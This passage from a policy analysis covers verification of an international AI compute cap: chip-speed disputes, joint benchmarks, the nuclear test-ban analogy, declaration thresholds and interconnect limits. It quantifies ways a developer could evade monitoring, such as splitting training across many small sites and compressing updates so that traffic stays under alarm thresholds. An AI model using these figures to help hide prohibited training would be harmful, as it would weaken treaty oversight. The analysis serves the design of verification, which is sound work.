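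Sparsity and number formats can each double a chip's quoted speed. AMD specifies its MI300X at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second for ordinary data and 2,615 trillion with sparsity, when the chip can skip zeros. The treaty threshold would allow 12 of these chips under the first figure and 6 under the second. *AscendFHE* lists the 910B3 at 590 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, twice its 16-bit speed.

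Software can also make up for a number format that the hardware lacks. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a later Ascend chip without native 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and reports that 8-bit integers give comparable efficiency. That result is for inference, so it does not show that integers would work as well in training. The first-generation Ascend 910A has no matrix units for 32-bit numbers, and its specification lists no 32-bit throughput. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) approximates each 32-bit multiplication on this chip with three 16-bit ones, which would give a peak of about 85 trillion 32-bit operations per second.

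A company selling chips has reason to quote a high speed, while a country under a cap has reason to quote a low one, so specifications published before negotiations began are useful evidence against a later, lower declaration. A verifier should archive them early, including versions the manufacturer has since replaced.

### Test runs by the owner

A benchmark measures the chip together with its software and settings. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Huawei chips at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. The 910B reached 259 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 88% of its theoretical maximum of 294.9 trillion. The newer 910C has two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, and each die reached 324 trillion out of a theoretical 378.9 trillion. The researchers caution that their results depend on the current maturity of Huawei's software.

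If both dies can sustain that speed together, a 910C performs at least 648 trillion operations per second, which would allow 24 chips under the threshold. Rahman's comparison of chip groups gives 600 trillion, which would allow 26, and the theoretical peak of 758 trillion would allow only 20. A measurement can therefore rule out a figure that is too low, though it cannot establish the chip's maximum.

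A measurement does not establish a chip's maximum performance, because the owner may have lowered the clock speed, limited the power, left cores switched off or used inefficient software. Any of these would make the chip look slower than it is. Software alone can make a large difference. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication* left the programming tool Triton-Ascend out of its comparison because the tool's routines were far slower than those in Huawei's own library.

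The measured speed also depends on the test task. If the task needs little arithmetic for each byte of data, the benchmark measures memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. *SGEMM-cube* puts the threshold at about 153 operations per byte for an A100, 213 for an Ascend 910A and 295 for an H100. A test of arithmetic speed should therefore multiply large, dense matrices, which need many operations per byte.

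Comparisons based on everyday use are even harder to interpret. Qi reported in Hong Kong's *The Standard* on a WeChat article claiming that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, had found the 910C up to 60% as fast as an H100 at inference. That figure matches the 600 trillion operations per second in Rahman's list almost exactly, but it also fits a chip with a theoretical speed of 758 trillion (77% of an H100's) and weaker software or slower memory.

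### Joint tests on randomly chosen chips

A joint test removes some of the owner's control. The verifier picks chips from the racks, so the owner cannot prepare a slow one. The verifier's engineers bring their own programs, try every number format, fill the matrices with data that has few zeros, and time the runs on their own equipment. They also ask for the highest clock speed and power that the cooling can handle.

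Testing a random sample of chips can reveal whether the owner has mixed faster chips among slow ones. If 10% of a large stock were faster, a sample of 29 would include at least one of them with 95% probability. If only 1% were faster, the verifier would need to test 299 for the same probability. But a larger sample does not help if every chip has the same hidden limit on its clock speed, because they will all give the same low reading.

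The engineers could compare their timings with the chip's own performance counters, which on the H100 cover operations, memory traffic and power. Ansari considers these counters weak against a determined opponent, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging. An owner who controls the firmware might be able to falsify the counts.

In such a test, the owner would let a rival learn how to get the most out of its chip, and the verifier would reveal some of its own methods through its programs. If either side holds back its best software to avoid this, the measured speed will be too low.

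### Upper bounds from the hardware

An upper bound on the chip's speed assumes that every circuit works and the software is perfect. The simplest version starts by dividing the area of the die by the area of one core to find how many cores could fit. According to CSET, the compute die of the first Ascend 910 measures 456 square millimetres and each core measures 5.7. If the 910B used a die of the same size, it could hold at most 80 such cores. At 1.8 gigahertz, they would perform about 1,250 trillion operations per second, four times the listed speed of the 910B3.

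That bound is far too high, because a chip also needs space for its cache, connections and control circuits. The bound falls as the owner reveals more about the chip. The first 910 had 32 cores on its die, and CSET considers it possible that the 910B does too, with only 20 to 25 of them active because of manufacturing faults. Thirty-two working cores would perform 501 trillion operations per second. If the inactive cores are defective, no software can make them work, so the owner would want to prove that they are defective. The verifier would have to examine the circuits to check this.

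The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on the die and how fast they can switch. It does not determine an exact maximum clock speed, so the parties would have to agree on one. Assuming 2 gigahertz instead of 1.8 raises the bound for 32 cores to 557 trillion operations per second.

Power use provides a separate check. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 uses up to 700 watts to perform 989 trillion operations per second, or 1.4 trillion per watt. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* cites an estimate of 400 watts for the 910B. At the H100's efficiency, that would allow 565 trillion operations per second, and a chip made with an older process is unlikely to be more efficient. But the power rating may be an adjustable setting, so the verifier would have to inspect the power supply and cooling, and repeat the calculation if the owner improved them.

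Memory bandwidth gives a useful bound on a chip's speed only for some kinds of work. The 910B's memory supplies about 1.6 trillion bytes per second. Generating text for a single user takes about one 16-bit operation per byte read, so the memory limits this work to less than 1% of the chip's peak speed. However, it can support large matrix multiplications at close to full speed.

For a 20-core 910B, the measured lower bound is 259 trillion, and the bound from 32 cores at 1.8 gigahertz is 501 trillion, almost twice as high.

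### What a twofold gap means under a cap

A joint test confirms that the accelerator reaches its declared speed of 320 trillion operations per second, but the physical evidence cannot rule out 640 trillion. Under the threshold of 15,840 trillion, the owner may keep 49 chips outside monitoring if the declared speed is used, or 24 if the upper bound is used. The table shows how much computation each group could do in a year at 40% utilisation.

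| Rule used | If the true speed is 320 trillion | If the true speed is 640 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Count at 320 trillion: 49 chips | 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Count at 640 trillion: 24 chips | 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP |

If the lower figure is wrong, 49 chips could complete a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP in two and a half years instead of five. Worst-case counting halves the owner's allowance unnecessarily if the upper figure is wrong. Using the midpoint of 480 trillion would allow 33 chips, whose real capacity would be either a third above the threshold or a third below it.

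The gap matters more for a national stock of chips. A hundred thousand of these chips could perform 4 × 10^26 FLOP a year at the declared speed and 8 × 10^26 at the upper bound. The difference is enough for 400 training runs at the 10^24 FLOP cap.

### Laboratory tests for H200 exports

The United States already requires independent tests of some AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a third-party laboratory to review every shipment of H200s or comparable chips before it leaves for China. The laboratory may test a representative sample it picks from a batch. It must confirm that total processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the memory mounted with the chip are "at or below" the figures in the licence application.

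The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It must not be controlled by a company based in China or certain other countries, or hold a financial stake in any party to the sale. It must not benefit from the export except through its testing fee. The Bureau can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason.

Confirming that a chip's performance is "at or below" a figure requires an upper bound, but a benchmark alone gives only a lower bound. A laboratory could use design data from Nvidia to establish the upper bound, but the rule prescribes no test method, sample size or margin of error. These omissions may matter little for the H200, because its total processing performance is about 25% below the limit of 21,000. But AMD's MI325X is within about half a percent of the limit, so even a small measurement error could change the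 result.

The rule does not list peak power consumption among the figures the laboratory must confirm. It also does not require any test after export, when new firmware could change how the chip runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release that the testing would verify "performance and security", but all four named checks concern performance. Tang and Tran point out that sending the chips through an American laboratory also allows the United States to collect a 25% tariff, and that the licence conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China.

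A treaty could borrow the sampling and the rules on financial independence. But China is very unlikely to accept an American laboratory as the sole judge of Huawei's chips, so the parties would need a joint laboratory or one on each side. They would also need the manufacturer's cooperation. An American exporter has a commercial reason to cooperate, but a Chinese chipmaker might not.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

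The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade over a similar problem. To check the 150-kiloton limit in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, each country could record the other's explosions with seismic instruments, but it had to convert the strength of the signal into an explosive yield. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general formula:

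**magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site**

The American values for A and B came from explosions of known size, mostly in Nevada. The hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looked larger than an equal one in Nevada. American scientists had seen the effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

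In 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit. The following year its scientific panel accepted that a correction was needed, but recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to account properly for the geology.

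Others thought the method itself was inadequate. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued that distant seismic stations could not measure yields accurately enough. The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX, which measures how quickly the shock wave crushes a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. Van der Vink and Paine believe that officials exaggerated the seismic uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. Paine was not a neutral observer, because he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had arranged its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan.

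In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch CORRTEX measure an American explosion. CORRTEX reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Soviet seismic instruments gave 140, and the US government insisted that the test had complied. CORRTEX's error was within the 30% that the administration claimed for it. The treaty finally entered into force in December 1990, with a new protocol that allowed both methods for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. If a test above that size had an unusual layout, the verifying country could also demand a reference test with a standard layout.

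A compute agreement could use the same kind of calibration. Engineers from both countries could run a test program on a chip whose speed they agree on, and then on the disputed one. They would have to watch for an error like the one in Kazakhstan, because a program tuned for Nvidia's chips may run poorly on Huawei's. Here the error would make the Huawei chip look slower than it is. The parties should also agree on a margin of error in advance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1970s when they agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches of their nuclear test limit a year.

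The statistics of the nuclear case apply less well to chips. Officials at first estimated that seismic measurements of an explosion's size were uncertain by a factor of two. Combining two independent methods would have reduced that factor to 1.6, and combining three would have reduced it to 1.5, because random errors partly cancel. Repeated tests of a chip that its owner has slowed down will all understate its performance, so averaging them does not help. The owner also knows this in advance, whereas a country that exploded 300 kilotons had only about one chance in 40 of a reading at or below 150, and the error could just as easily have made the explosion look even larger.

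Unlike a bomb's yield, a chip's useful speed can rise for years after the test as its software improves. The first Ascend 910 was faster than Nvidia's V100 on paper but slower in practice, and XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* says users mainly blamed the software. The writer regarded the Ascend family as an alternative to Nvidia only for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips* later reported that the team had used at least 1,000 chips for training work. The claim comes from the team and the Shenzhen city government. If the improvement is real, a test made with the earlier software would have understated what the chips could contribute to training. A measured speed would therefore need an expiry date, and the parties would need to repeat the joint test after each major change to the firmware or the mathematical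 software. The physical upper bound would remain valid unless the hardware, clock limit or power supply changed.

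## Setting the cluster size above which chips must be declared

Inspectors cannot visit every computer that contains a chip, even if the parties agree on how fast each chip is. An agreement therefore needs a declaration line, a cluster size above which owners must register their chips and accept monitoring. Nobody monitors chips in smaller clusters. Negotiators want the line high enough to spare hobbyists and small laboratories, but low enough that nobody can complete a prohibited training run below it.

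### The line at 16 H100-equivalents

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, partly because they doubt that governments could enforce a lower one. They expect inspectors to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the threshold by accident. Each government would submit a register of the clusters above the threshold and update it every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and the links between them.

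The draft also has to define a cluster, since an owner could otherwise describe two racks in one room as separate clusters. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a joint task over a network. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building exceed the threshold, while two only meet it and are exempt. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that the figure is 25 gigabits per second because almost no connection outside a data centre is that fast, and developers generally considered home internet connections too slow for training.

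The rule on joint tasks already forbids developers from training one model across many small sites. But an inspector who finds 16 chips in an office may be unable to prove that those chips are working with others elsewhere, and the owner can deny it.

A dispute over chip speed increases the uncertainty about how much computing capacity an undeclared site can have. If an accelerator declared at 320 trillion operations per second really performs 640 trillion, an undeclared site can have twice the capacity the threshold is supposed to allow.

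How much an undeclared site matters also depends on the compute cap. Suppose a site just within the declaration threshold trains at 8 bits and 40% utilisation for 740 days. At the draft's threshold of 16 H100s, it would perform 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so two such sites would together exceed the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues have a threshold of about 100 H100s and a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which an evader would need about 200 undeclared sites to reach. With Aguirre's threshold of about 1,000 H100s and the same cap, it would take about 20. These estimates ignore the losses from splitting the training across sites. Lowering the draft's threshold to 8 H100s, which Scher and colleagues consider possible, would raise the number of sites needed to exceed its cap from two to three.

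### Training across small sites

When the drafters set the threshold, they assumed that small sites with slow connections could not usefully train a model together. In one common way of dividing the work, each site holds a copy of the model, and the sites exchange corrections after every batch of examples. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that for a model like DeepSeek-V3, over a connection of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take eight days and the whole run 5,000 years.

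Low-communication training reduces this traffic. Each site trains on many batches alone before it exchanges a compressed summary of its changes. DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, cut the traffic by a factor of up to 500 with little loss of performance. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates from later experiments that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six.

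Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training runs that one organisation coordinates across its own sites from runs to which volunteers contribute without a central owner. AI companies already openly train models across their own sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Volunteer networks are smaller, but they may have no operator whom a verifier could order to stop. Kryś and colleagues stress that in both cases developers still need as many chips as before, although they can spread them out more.

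By late 2025, the largest volunteer training runs had used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models. Epoch AI estimated that such runs were growing twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading companies, but thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. This gap is somewhat reassuring under a law like California's, which applies above 10^26 FLOP, but much less so under a treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which is less than double what volunteers had already used.

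### Rahman's simulation

Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a determined developer could do below the draft's line. Each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents and an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second, a 250th of the draft's limit on links. The authorities are actively searching for the sites. A run may last up to 740 days, a limit that comes from this formula:

**longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware + growth of software + growth of spending)**

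There is a limit to how long a training run is worth continuing, because a developer who started later with better chips, better methods and more money would finish with a better model. At today's growth rates the limit is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow growth to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, which would raise the limit to 740 days. The more the treaty slows growth, the longer an evader can usefully train. A longer run also gives the authorities more time to find it, but he calculates that even six months would be enough to exceed the thresholds.

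The simulator applies several efficiency factors to the number of operations performed. Exchanging updates infrequently reduces the total by 2% to 10%, and compressing them reduces it by about 1%. The largest reduction usually occurs because the copies of the model drift apart. Each learns from different data, and the average of two good copies can be worse than either. After this reduction, between 15% and 90% of the compute remains useful, depending on the size of the model and the number of copies. More is lost if the model is too large for one site and the developer divides it between several. Rahman calls the remainder local-equivalent compute, because a single data centre could do the same training with that amount.

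He then adjusts for quality. A small site can hold only a small model, so a developer with a lot of compute must train it on far more data than is ideal for its size. Quality-adjusted compute is the amount of compute that would produce an equally good model in one data centre if the developer could choose the best model size.

| Local-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Sites | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
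|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (as for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The first run comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP before the quality adjustment because it uses two sites, the fewest that can reach the target. Its chips perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, and this figure would count toward the draft treaty's cap, which applies to operations performed and makes no allowance for inefficiency.

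Larger runs give an evader less useful compute for the money. Going from the 10^25 run to the 10^26 run multiplies the cost by more than 120 but the quality-adjusted compute by only about three. The 4,706 sites would hold about 75,000 H100s. In one data centre, at 8 bits and 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 3.8 × 10^27 operations in 740 days, 180 times the quality-adjusted figure. The simulated model has 180 billion parameters and trains on 51 times the ideal amount of data. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, it would need at least 90 trillion tokens. Rahman acknowledges that this is more than anyone is known to have collected from the open web, and that repeating data would lower the quality further. His quality adjustment probably penalises the smaller runs too much, because developers often overtrain small models deliberately to make them cheaper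 to use.

The estimates also differ in how far they go beyond published experiments. The largest run of this kind that Rahman found, Covenant-72B, produced a model with 72.7 billion parameters using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. He fitted his main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. The 10^26 estimate extends those results to thousands of sites. More cautious assumptions about dividing a model between sites would almost halve the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-site run. The 10^24 estimate is much safer because it needs only two copies of a model a quarter larger than Covenant-72B, and three to four times as many operations.

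Covenant-72B is still imperfect evidence that training is possible below the declaration threshold. Each participant used eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, about 18 H100-equivalents, so the draft would have required every site to be declared. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims to have trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, earlier, in July 2025. The claim comes from its own press release, and a parameter count alone does not show how much compute a run used. That run's connections were also ten times faster than those in Rahman's simulation.

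His costs cover only chips, servers and networking. Buildings, electricity and staff would add to them, most of all for the runs with hundreds or thousands of sites.

### A memory limit beside the speed limit

Scher and colleagues have since added Rahman's proposed memory limit of 1,280 GB to their draft, and MIRI gives the same figure. The limit means undeclared sites can hold only smaller models, so an evader must either overtrain a small model or split a larger one between sites, both of which are less efficient.

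Six of the nine groups of chips compared earlier have more memory than the new rule allows for an exemption. The groups of H100, TPU v5e and TPU v6e chips remain exempt, and the H100 and TPU v5e groups have exactly the maximum amount allowed.

Rahman's cheapest configurations for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP both use sites with 16 H100s, so the new rule leaves the cost estimates of $1.6 million and $3.8 billion unchanged. The rule has more effect on runs between those sizes, for which sites with more memory are cheapest. In May 2026, Rahman's full paper put the increase in cost at 50%, well below MIRI's claim a month earlier that the rule "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. Extending the rule to sites with exactly 1,280 GB would make little practical difference, because two sites with 15 H100s each could still exceed 10^24 FLOP in 740 days.

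The memory limit is more useful when the parties dispute a chip's speed. Suppose the accelerator that may perform either 320 or 640 trillion operations per second has 64 GB of memory, as Huawei's Ascend 910B does. The memory limit allows 20 of these chips at an undeclared site, whichever speed is correct. Even at 640 trillion operations per second, the 20 chips together have the capacity of only 13 H100s, so the parties could set the threshold for this chip without agreeing on its speed. They would still need agreed speeds for chips with little memory and for calculating a country's total capacity.

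### Work split between cloud providers

A developer who rents chips can also split a training run between accounts or cloud companies so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Researchers call this compute structuring, after structuring, the practice of breaking up bank deposits to avoid reports to the authorities. It should be easier to detect than a network of private sites, because cloud companies keep their own records of what their customers rent.

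In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose that providers first compare each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second and traffic between servers. A job counts as training if it reaches all three, and as potential training if it reaches only one or two. The threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal one, for example 10^24 where developers must report runs of 10^26. Software then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total reaches the legal threshold, the case goes to an inspector. A developer can add fake activity to disguise a job, but this does not reduce the number of operations that training needs.

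Seferis and Fist did not test the method on real workloads. Their argument assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, that these companies verify their customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a regulator, which they do only partly at present. Because the software adds up jobs customer by customer, providers would also have to find out who controls each customer. The time limit is another weak point, because Seferis and Fist expect a developer to want a finished model within about 18 months, whereas Rahman's evader under a treaty would wait two years.

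Seferis and Fist accept that their method fails if the parts of a run exchange almost no data. They think this is unlikely for frontier models, because even a thousandth of the normal traffic would be large and sent at regular intervals. Kryś and colleagues are less confident, because INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and its operators could have varied the interval. Kryś and colleagues also think that work on identity checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly.

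A low cap would give providers much more to check. In Seferis and Fist's example, the providers' threshold is one hundredth of the legal one. At that ratio, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would require providers to examine every job above 10^22 FLOP. A single H100 can perform that many operations in about five months at 8 bits and 40% utilisation, so a very large number of ordinary customers could come under suspicion.

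Private sites have no cloud provider to keep such records, and internet companies can see little of what passes between the sites because most traffic is encrypted. Rahman estimates that a site in a 10^25 run would need less than 40 megabits per second, below the average upload speed of an American household. He rates monitoring internet traffic as almost useless against this kind of evasion.

### Chip registries and whistleblowers

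A registry that records who owns each chip does not depend on recognising suspicious sites. It suits distributed training runs because they need more chips than the same runs in one data centre. How well it works depends on how many chips it misses. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, so a registry that accounted for 99.9% of them would leave 15,700 unrecorded. That is too few for the 10^26 run, which needs 75,000 H100s, but enough for the 10^25 run, which needs 544, or the 10^24 run, which needs 32.

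The draft treaty asks governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales but does not require a registry of all chips. Scher and colleagues chose this approach because they expect few chips to remain outside the larger clusters once those are all registered. Rahman's result weakens that argument, since 32 such chips are enough to break the cap. Old chips are also a problem, because newer training methods can combine different types. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of networks that do this, describes a run in June 2026 that used thousands of mixed processors, including gaming cards, to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

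Whistleblowing becomes more effective as the network grows, because each site needs people to install and repair the equipment, and any of them might report it. Rahman recommends rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. MIRI expects an illegal network to need tens of thousands of sites, and concludes that its operators could never be sure of everyone's silence. However, the runs in Rahman's paper need between 2 and 4,706 sites. A few trusted people could look after two sites, and a purchase of $1.6 million would hardly attract attention. Rahman considers whistleblowing highly effective against private evaders but weak against governments, since one country's reward scheme cannot easily reach people working on another country's secret programme.

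A verifier could therefore have some confidence that nobody is secretly training with 10^26 FLOP on clusters too small to require declaration, but much less confidence about training runs of 10^24 FLOP. Governments that want a cap of 10^24 FLOP would need a nearly complete record of individual chips, or would have to accept that a few small violations may go unnoticed.

### The burden on universities and small firms

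Lowering the threshold would catch some smaller sites, but it would also require many owners who have nothing to do with frontier AI to declare their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that owners of small clusters move their chips to a shared data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do, and they do not consider this onerous. It could be harder for a university hospital that trains models on patient records and has to keep those records on its own premises.

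A fixed line also becomes stricter as chips improve. By Rahman's figures, eight of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 system would exceed both the speed limit and the memory limit. A laboratory that replaced a server of eight H100s with one of eight GB200 chips would have to admit inspectors or move the server.

Negotiators could reduce this burden by separating registration from inspection. A registry could record every sale of a chip as fast as an H100, while only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents would have to accept monitoring. A university with ten chips would then file a form, keep its machines, and account for the chips until the end of their lives. The draft counts a broken chip in a declared cluster as working until officials certify its destruction. A registry of individual chips would need a similar rule, because otherwise owners could report working chips as scrap.

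## Restricting the links between chips and other design features

A register shows where chips are, but not whether their owner is training new models on them or running existing ones. Arms-control negotiators had a comparable problem with aircraft in the 1970s. SALT II limited heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union also used bomber airframes as tankers and patrol planes. The treaty exempted such a plane only if it had "functionally related observable differences". These were features, detectable by satellite, that showed the plane could not do a bomber's job. For example, a plane without bomb-bay doors cannot drop bombs. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers based on a Myasishchev bomber, and the treaty would have given it six months to modify them to have such differences.

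The differences had to be functional because a mark alone proves little. The United States later put rounded fairings on the wing roots of the B-52G bombers that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could identify those bombers. But a B-52G could carry the missiles just as well without the fairings, so Soviet analysts had to trust that every bomber carrying missiles had them.

A design restriction on AI hardware is meant to make large-scale training difficult in a way that an inspector can check physically. An inspector can find out whether two servers share a fast link by looking for the cable and measuring its speed, whereas finding out what a cluster computed last year requires records of its work. If large-scale training needs the link and running existing models does not, a cluster without it is unlikely to be training a large model. The restriction is useful only as long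 as that condition holds.

### Why training needs fast links between servers

Developers usually train many copies of a large model at once, each on its own group of chips. After every step, the groups exchange and average their gradients, which contain one proposed correction for each parameter. Each group therefore sends and receives about as much data per step as the model contains.

When the same groups serve users, each one receives questions and returns answers independently of the others. Traffic inside a group stays heavy because its chips still divide the model between them. Training and inference differ in the traffic between groups, so a limit has to apply there.

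Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradient takes up 1.34 terabytes (TB). If a training step lasts ten seconds, a group has to send 134 GB per second and receive as much again. For inference, they assume a group of 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token:

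72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.44 million bytes per second, or 1.44 MB/s

Training would therefore need more than 100,000 times as much traffic as inference. Both estimates are rough, but even if each were wrong by a factor of ten, training would still need more than 1,000 times as much.

### Fixed sets, missing cables and external limiters

Kulp and colleagues, in a 2024 report for the US research organisation RAND, proposed building the limit into the chips. Their "fixed set" is a small group of chips that exchange data at full speed with each other but only slowly with all other chips. A buyer could run a large model on one set but could not efficiently combine many sets. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a US policy proposal, suggests selling chips in fixed sets as one way to make them less useful for prohibited purposes after export.

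No manufacturer makes chips with such a limit, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative. He also cites a limit that the US Bureau of Industry and Security discussed in a request for comment, under which a chip could exchange less than 1 GB/s with chips outside an authorised group. That limit may be too generous, because although it would severely slow ordinary training of a model like DeepSeek-R1, the training methods described below need much less bandwidth.

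An owner could restrict the links between existing chips by removing cables. Large AI data centres usually have a back-end network, which carries traffic between chips, and a front-end network, which connects the servers to users and storage. Inspectors could check fairly easily that the back-end switches and cables were gone, but the owner could then send gradients over the front-end network. A single 400-gigabit-per-second port carries 50 GB/s, so the front-end network needs a limit as well.

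An external limiter restricts what passes through the cables and leaves the chips unchanged. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) credits Scher and Thiergart with exploring how networking equipment could do this. Ansari expects external limits on cluster size to be possible in the near term, while limits built into chips would have to wait for new designs. In April 2026 he could find no quantitative analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while allowing other large computations.

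### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin provided some initial measurements in July 2026. Scher, the first author of the draft treaty, supervised the project. Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, and connected them by an ordinary Ethernet link of 100 gigabits per second (12.5 GB/s). They recorded the traffic between the servers during training and inference tasks.

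| Task | Model | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and a Mixtral model (3.7 billion) | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training, one exchange every 500 steps | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | almost none between exchanges, 150 to 200 MB/s during them |
| Text generation | Llama 2 (70 billion) | about 10 kB/s |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL | peaks near 700 kB/s |
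| Video generation | Wan2.2 | below 1 MB/s, in bursts with long gaps |

Video needed less traffic than they had feared, because the chips spend a long time computing each clip. Images were the most demanding permitted task. Based on these results, they proposed capping traffic between servers at 1 MB/s. A hard limit at that rate would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. The cap could instead serve as an alarm that alerts the verifier to faster traffic, with a separate alarm if more than 2 GB passed in an hour.

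Another attempt to evade the cap used DiLoCo, a low-communication training method, which cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The exchanges still stood out because each was at least 150 times the cap.

That was a basic version of DiLoCo. Rahman's simulator assumes that developers compress updates 150-fold, based on Covenant-72B, which achieved 146-fold compression with negligible loss of quality. Compression of 150-fold would shrink the 100 GB to about 0.7 GB. The ordinary run would have taken at least 80 minutes to send its 10 TB at 2 GB/s. Sending 0.7 GB over the same period would require only about 140 kB/s, which would trigger neither alarm and could be mistaken for image generation. It is uncertain whether compression works that well with 500 steps between exchanges, but the test does not rule it out.

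A larger model makes this evasion harder. For DeepSeek-R1, an update stored at four bytes per parameter would be 2.7 TB, or 18 GB after compression. Sending the compressed update at 1 MB/s takes five hours. If a step lasts ten seconds and the groups exchange updates every 30 steps, every five minutes of computing requires five hours of sending, so training is 60 times slower. With 500 steps between exchanges, it is less than four times slower. The cap's value for large models therefore depends heavily on how long the copies can train alone before quality suffers.

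### Whose equipment measures the traffic

The prototype measured traffic with software on the developer's own servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable", since the developer could alter the readings. The software took a reading every 15 seconds, so a developer could time bursts to fall between readings, although those bursts would still count toward the hourly alarm. It covered only the main network card and the connections inside each server. A full version would have to cover all the remaining ports, including the management network that technicians use for repairs.

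A limiter on separate hardware would be harder to falsify. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design, an engineering firm, built a prototype in 2026 that limits the traffic of each tray (a drawer in a server rack that holds a few chips). It uses data processing units, network cards with their own processors, so the limit does not have to depend on software running on the server's main processor. It is unclear how far Amodo has got, but the limiter was probably a demonstration, with most of the engineering still to come. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot as a system for recomputing work. The anonymous software project *Fides* refers to a status report in which Amodo graded work on new network taps and bandwidth limits as "not started".

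The two parties could also each build a limiter and connect the two in series, as Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* suggests for international agreements. The slower device sets the speed, so neither party has to trust the other's hardware to enforce the limit. Each would still want assurance that the other's device was not copying its data, but the owner can encrypt everything before it reaches the limiters, which only have to count bytes. This is a considerable advantage over methods that examine the content of the traffic.

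### Bandwidth limits outside declared data centres

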